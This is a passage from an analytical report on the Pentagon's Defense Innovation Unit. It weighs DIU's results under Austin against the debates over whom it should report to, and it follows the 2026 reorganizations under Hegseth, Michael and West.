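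The transition figures are less impressive than the budget. From fiscal 2016 through 2023, DIU awarded 450 prototype agreements, and 62 of them led to production awards. DIU reports this as a rate of 51 percent because it counts only projects that had finished at least one prototype. In fiscal 2024, its first full fiscal year under Austin, DIU awarded 81 more prototype contracts, worth $403.8 million, and 13 products made the transition, according to Beck. That was more than the eight transitions Federal News Network reported for fiscal 2021, but fewer than the 17 it reported for fiscal 2022, DIU's last full fiscal year under Shyu.

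That is not a fair test of Austin's decision. A prototype takes one to two years, so most of the projects that made the transition in 2024 had probably started before Beck arrived. He was also aiming for bigger purchases, and a count of projects doesn't measure their size. But anyone who argues that the direct line to Austin quickly increased DIU's output needs other evidence.

The wait could last years. GAO reports that DIU finished two prototypes of a small underwater vehicle for the Navy in 2019, and the Navy signed a production contract for one of them in 2023. The other still had no buyer at the end of that fiscal year.

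### Replicator

Replicator was the first big test of DIU 3.0. Hicks announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems were meant for use against China and had to be cheap enough for commanders to risk losing them. Hicks also wanted to find out what slowed the department down, so that the department could repeat the process with other technology.

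Shyu said DIU led Replicator, while GAO names the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group as its leader. Both descriptions make sense because Hicks's steering group made the decisions and Beck ran the working group responsible for carrying them out. DIU also used its own contracting method for part of the effort. It asked companies for small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and had made awards by August. Separately, it hired software developers to help different kinds of drones work together, which took five months from concept to award.

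In May 2025, three months before the deadline, Beck told Congress that the department would field "multiple thousands" of systems that summer. He said that nearly 100 contractors and major subcontractors were taking part, and that about 75 percent of the companies supplying the systems came from outside the traditional defense industry. A second round of Replicator, for defense against small drones, had already begun.

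These numbers are good evidence that DIU had brought new companies into a large program, but they don't show that the military received thousands of systems on time. Beck gave a forecast but did not say how many systems had arrived, and he said the first round would only "begin to field this summer." If so, nearly all of the deliveries had to happen in the last few weeks before the deadline.

### Whether DIU could measure its own results

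GAO spent almost two years reviewing DIU and concluded in February 2025 that it could not tell whether DIU 3.0 was working. DIU 3.0 had a broad aim, to use commercial technology to close the military's most critical gaps, but no measurable goals. DIU had intended to set them by February 2024. In September 2024 it still had not, and officials could not say when it would. They told GAO they were concentrating on carrying out the strategy and spending the budget.

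DIU had not been much better at this before. Only two of its five earlier performance goals had both targets and deadlines, and DIU missed the more important one, which was to award a contract within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO found that 85 percent of the awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023 took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172 days. DIU kept the target but called it an ideal it was unlikely to reach soon.

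Even 172 days is fast for the Pentagon, and GAO found that military partners and companies valued DIU's knowledge of the market. One DIU project attracted 132 proposals for a communications network in space. But DIU had five times as much money as the year before and no agreed way to show what the extra money bought. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting measurable goals with deadlines.

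### How much to credit to the reporting line

DIU gained direct access to Austin at the same time as a new director, much more money and closer attention from Hicks, so the effects of these changes are difficult to separate. The best case for the reporting line is the access itself. Brown had gone more than a year without meeting Hicks in person, whereas Beck set the agenda for Hicks's steering group and, according to GAO, joined Pentagon bodies that dealt with budgets and requirements, over which DIU had never had any power. Austin also visited DIU's headquarters in December 2024 and told the staff that their work was making a difference to the entire world (Vergun, 2024, *Austin*).

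Hicks could have given DIU some of this attention without moving it. According to the Department of Defense (2024), her effort to remove barriers to innovation began in November 2022, five months before Austin's memo, and had identified nearly 50 barriers. However, a director who reports to an under secretary would have found it harder to run meetings of service secretaries and combatant commanders.

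DIU's budget growth is less closely tied to the change in reporting line. Congress had already increased DIU's budget sharply for fiscal 2023, while DIU was under Shyu, and the idea behind the House's billion-dollar plan also came from that period. Austin's decision may have made appropriators more willing to trust DIU with that much money, but there is no direct evidence of this. Beck called the flexible funding a "key enabler" of DIU's speed. He said the direct reporting line and good working relationships with the under secretaries helped keep projects matched to what commanders needed.

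DIU also kept its larger budget when the arrangement changed again. Beck resigned in August 2025, and the under secretary for Research and Engineering took over as acting director. Spencer Fane's *Defense Innovation Unit*, a law firm's guide for drone companies, puts DIU's fiscal 2026 funding at roughly $979 million, almost the same as in 2024.

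## Whether DIU should answer to the Research and Engineering office

Austin's decision and the law that followed made DIU report directly to the Secretary, but DIU's supporters still disagreed about who should supervise it. Some thought it needed the backing of a leader at the top of the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025, wanted one official to lead all the department's innovation offices, including DIU. Arguably, neither arrangement would help much unless the military changed how it bought things.

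### The case for a patron at the top

DIU cannot write a requirement or spend a service's production money, so its director has to persuade people who can. They are more likely to cooperate with someone who has the Secretary's backing. A small office also struggles to get funding when its request goes through an under secretary with much larger organizations to fund.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, set up a commission on the military's slow adoption of new technology. Mark Esper, a defense secretary under President Trump, and Deborah Lee James, an Air Force secretary under President Obama, led it. Its final report, *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024), recommended that DIU report to the Deputy Secretary, one level below where Austin had already put it. Under this proposal, DIU would complement R&E and the Acquisition and Sustainment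 office, and share what it learned from startups and investors with both.

In June 2023, a group of investors and executives from companies such as Anduril and Palantir welcomed Austin's decision and urged him to give DIU more staff and money. Michael Brown, by then a venture capital partner, was one of them. They knew the obstacles firsthand, but they also stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more from companies like theirs.

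The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Michael Bloomberg, took a similar view in January 2025. Its *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* describes DIU as the head of a network of around 300 innovation organizations in the services and combatant commands. The paper credits this to DIU's "re-elevation as a direct report", but also to its local offices, contracting methods and the staff it had placed in the commands, so it is hard to tell how much the reporting line contributed.

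The board also found that companies new to defense still did not know where to start. This was 21 months after Austin's memo, and Congress had since given DIU nearly $1 billion. The board proposed expanding DIU into a "Sherpa" that would guide companies from first contact to production. A skeptic could argue that direct access to the Secretary had not yet done much for the companies it was meant to help.

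Reporting directly to the secretary of defense also helps DIU only if the secretary stays interested in it. Carter admitted in 2016 that he could not let everybody report to him, and a secretary managing a war may have no time for a small office in California, whereas an under secretary for research and engineering works on technology full time.

### The case for one chief technology officer

Hegseth argued the opposite in a January 9, 2026 memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*. He described the innovation offices as "a tangle of overlapping organizations and confused authority". In his view, many had started as ways around buying rules that the Defense Department had since replaced. He said the offices now competed for the same work, and companies did not know which to approach. He wanted the head of R&E, as the department's only chief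 technology officer, to set technical direction for all of it.

Brown liked the plan. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, that the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom" and that the result had become confusing. His support matters because he had complained of neglect while DIU was under R&E and had welcomed its removal. He was praising a clearer division of work and the changes to requirements and buying that Hegseth had ordered in November 2025, not asking to go back to the arrangement of 2022. He said the test would be whether the offices could deliver.

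The obvious objection to having DIU answer to the Research and Engineering office is that DIU had trouble getting money and attention when Shyu oversaw it as chief technology officer. Any under secretary who supervises several organizations will sometimes have good reasons to put another one ahead of DIU.

Most of the duplication is also outside R&E. The 300 or so organizations that the Defense Innovation Board counted belong to the services and combatant commands, while Hegseth's new structure put six under the chief technology officer's leadership. He did order the services to explain within 90 days how they would reduce overlap among their laboratories and innovation offices. He also kept two offices for companies to approach. The Mission Engineering and Integration Activity would tell industry which military problems needed solving, and DIU would look for products that companies had already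 built. A startup whose drone solves one of those problems could reasonably go to either.

### The case that the buyers matter more

LaPlante testified in March 2023 that a purchase depends on a requirement, a budget and a contract coming together. Moving DIU from one supervisor to another would not give it control of the requirement or the budget. This conclusion is an inference, because LaPlante was describing the buying system as a whole, but Shyu's complaint about the lack of "pull" from the buyers supports it.

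McNamara and colleagues explain why money for a good prototype is so hard to find. The fiscal 2023 request divided research and procurement money into more than 1,700 budget lines, nearly 700 of them under $20 million. A manager who saw a promising product halfway through the year needed advance approval from Congress to pay for it from another line if the shift exceeded $10 million or 20 percent, whichever was lower.

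Only one of their ten recommendations concerned DIU's position. They also wanted Congress to merge small budget lines and let the department move money after notifying the committees. They asked for a faster way to confirm that the military needed a commercial product, and for $250 million to help buy technologies that had done well in exercises.

Spending figures also suggest that the buyers are the main problem. The Defense Innovation Board estimated that venture-backed startups received less than 1 percent of the defense acquisition budget. By its count, investors had put more than $130 billion into the defense market since 2021, yet only a few of the new companies were beginning to produce at scale. A better-connected DIU could introduce many more startups to the Pentagon without changing those numbers much.

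But someone has to make the buyers change. LaPlante thought it usually took the Deputy Secretary to bring the three together, which supports the Atlantic Council commission's plan to have DIU report to the Deputy. Although a reporting line provides no money itself, it can help get a project in front of someone who can fund it.

### Beck's resignation and Michael's two jobs

Doug Beck resigned in late August 2025. Defense Department sources attributed his resignation to political pressure, according to Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech*. Reuters had reported that Pentagon officials were concerned about his donations to Democrats, and many in the department expected that he would eventually have to leave because the Biden administration had appointed him.

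Hegseth does not seem to have objected to Beck's methods. In March 2025 his office told the department to use DIU's style of contracting more widely and gave DIU's director a role in planning the change. In July Hegseth gave brigade-level commanders more authority to buy technology, which Defense One describes as building on Beck's work. Reporting directly to the Secretary may have helped Beck spread his ideas, but it did not protect his job. Brown, who reported to R&E, was appointed under Trump and stayed for more than a year and a half under Biden. These are only two cases, but a director whom the Secretary chooses and supervises may be more likely to lose the job when the administration changes.

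Emil Michael, Shyu's successor at R&E and a former Uber executive, then became acting director. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO Emil Michael becomes acting director of DIU* reports that Michael Dodd, who had worked at DIU since December 2022, became acting deputy director. Dodd was also Trump's nominee for a senior R&E post, which he held by January 2026.

Michael said DIU would stay independent of his office. Formally, it could, since he could run DIU as its acting director and answer to Hegseth in that role. But the director's legal right to advise the Secretary independently had little practical effect while Michael held both jobs. If DIU and R&E competed for the same money, he had to represent both. He could also use his influence as under secretary to help DIU.

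### What the January 2026 memo changed

Hegseth's memo restored part of R&E's old authority over DIU. But it also supported DIU's independence by giving the unit a more permanent status and keeping its director's link to the Secretary.

The first step was to make DIU a field activity, an organization under 10 U.S.C. § 191 that performs a function for the whole department. Hegseth wrote that this would secure "clear missions, streamlined governance, durable authorities". He had to certify the change to Congress and told Michael to prepare the paperwork. On January 14, DIU's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces New Director, Designation as Defense Field Activity* (2026) announced the new status and the choice of Owen West, a former assistant secretary for special operations, as director. Michael was to remain acting director until West took office that spring.

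Hegseth also made Michael responsible for DIU's "overall supervision" in "administrative, resource, and integration matters". This included checking that DIU's strategy fitted the department's, planning DIU's work and preparing its budget. Brown's 2022 dispute with the department had been about money and staff, so R&E regained influence over some of the things he had complained about. The change took effect when Hegseth signed the memo. Michael was still running DIU, so it had no separate director to object.

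Michael's supervision is "subject to" the authorities and relationships that 10 U.S.C. § 4127 gives DIU's director, including the direct line to the Secretary. Michael can therefore question DIU's budget request, but he cannot stop the director from taking an objection to Hegseth. The director must "coordinate" with Michael on strategy, resources and the choice of projects, which is a weaker duty than getting his approval. An official who oversees the budget may often get his way without a veto. Hegseth would presumably have to settle a serious disagreement.

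The director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new ways to use existing weapons, had also been a principal staff assistant, but only because of a department memo from January 6, 2025. Hegseth cancelled that status in one sentence. He could not do the same to DIU's director, because Congress had put that position in law. The Strategic Capabilities Office did keep a separate legal relationship with the Deputy Secretary.

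DIU also lost a role that its legal protection did not cover. Beck had chaired the Defense Innovation Working Group, which prepared decisions for the Pentagon's senior leaders. Hegseth abolished that group and the Defense Innovation Steering Group, replacing them with a CTO Action Group under Michael. DIU's director could still talk to Hegseth, but no longer ran the meetings that had given Beck much of his influence over the services. Michael would also review DIU's strategy and projects every year.

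The Department of War memo may help the buyers more by requiring the officials in charge of each group of weapons programs to set aside money for adding new technology quickly, starting with the fiscal 2028 budget. This could shorten the two-year budget delay that Shyu described. But Hegseth did not set a minimum, so officials who dislike the idea could reserve very little.

### West's reorganization and the AI portfolio

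In July 2026, West cut DIU's technology portfolios from seven (AI, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technologies) to three. *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (Bennet, 2026) lists the new priorities as unmanned systems, "kill webs" and "10x" technologies. A kill web is a network that connects sensors to weapons, so that one unit can find a target and another can attack it. "10x" usually means products many times better than those they replace. West's memo appeared on July 18 as DIU's *Director Memo* (2026), subtitled "Reorganization to Support the Revolution".

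AI therefore stopped being a separate portfolio, but DIU kept buying it. On December 4, DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reported that DIU and the Space Force had chosen Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake for Project Hydra. The companies will build software that lets the Space Force's separate ground systems share data without having to replace the hardware. Snowflake, which received its other transaction agreement from DIU in September, said its part would use AI to help produce a common picture of what is happening. This looks like kill-web work that uses AI. It is unclear how West divided the rest of the old AI portfolio.

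There is a reasonable argument for the change. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in January that AI is like electricity, something many systems need. He wanted the Pentagon to create programs that use AI rather than separate AI programs. Clark was talking about the department's wider AI strategy, but the same reasoning could apply to DIU. The risk is that work such as predictive health or supply chain analysis, which DIU was doing in 2021, has no obvious place among priorities built around combat.

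### Drone buying moves to another office

On July 1, 2026, about two weeks before West published his memo, the Pentagon created a Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. The manager would answer to the Deputy Secretary and oversee the development, purchase and fielding of all unmanned and autonomous systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Scanlon's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) described the change as a loss for the services. The Navy's program for medium-sized uncrewed ships was the one exception to the manager's authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*.

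It is less clear how much of DIU's own drone work moved, though DIU kept unmanned systems among its priorities. Most likely, DIU finds and tests new products while the manager's office buys them in large numbers. That would give DIU a buyer with both money and authority, which it has often lacked. But the two offices could also end up looking for the same companies, the kind of duplication Hegseth complained about in January.

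On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would combine the buying and use of drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he chose West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, to prepare it through an interim team called Project Agincourt. West also took over the unmanned systems office, which Hegseth wrote would "push decisions and dollars to the edge of our operational forces" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*).

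When West took a leave of absence from DIU, his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Metz had spent 25 years investing in venture capital and private equity funds and had led the Pentagon's billion-dollar Drone Dominance Program. A department official said that DIU was "in the same place" in the organization and that Metz reported directly to Hegseth as a principal staff assistant (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*). R&E's new supervision had not removed that direct reporting line. However, Metz was the fourth person to run DIU in about 14 months, counting Beck.

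West reported directly to Hegseth in his new job too, although the department had originally put the unmanned systems manager under the Deputy. Michael's part in the September announcements was to set up Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Hegseth had argued in January for one technology chief over all the innovation offices, but when he wanted drones quickly, he gave the job to someone who reported directly to him, much as Carter and Austin had done with DIU. The two decisions are compatible if R&E leads research and prototyping while West does the buying, but the second shows that Hegseth also saw the value of a short reporting line.

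The new command could matter more to DIU than another change of supervisor, because it may get buying powers like those of a military service. It still needs legislation. Under a November 30 memo, Project Agincourt must discuss those powers with Congress by the end of 2026, nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command ready to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).
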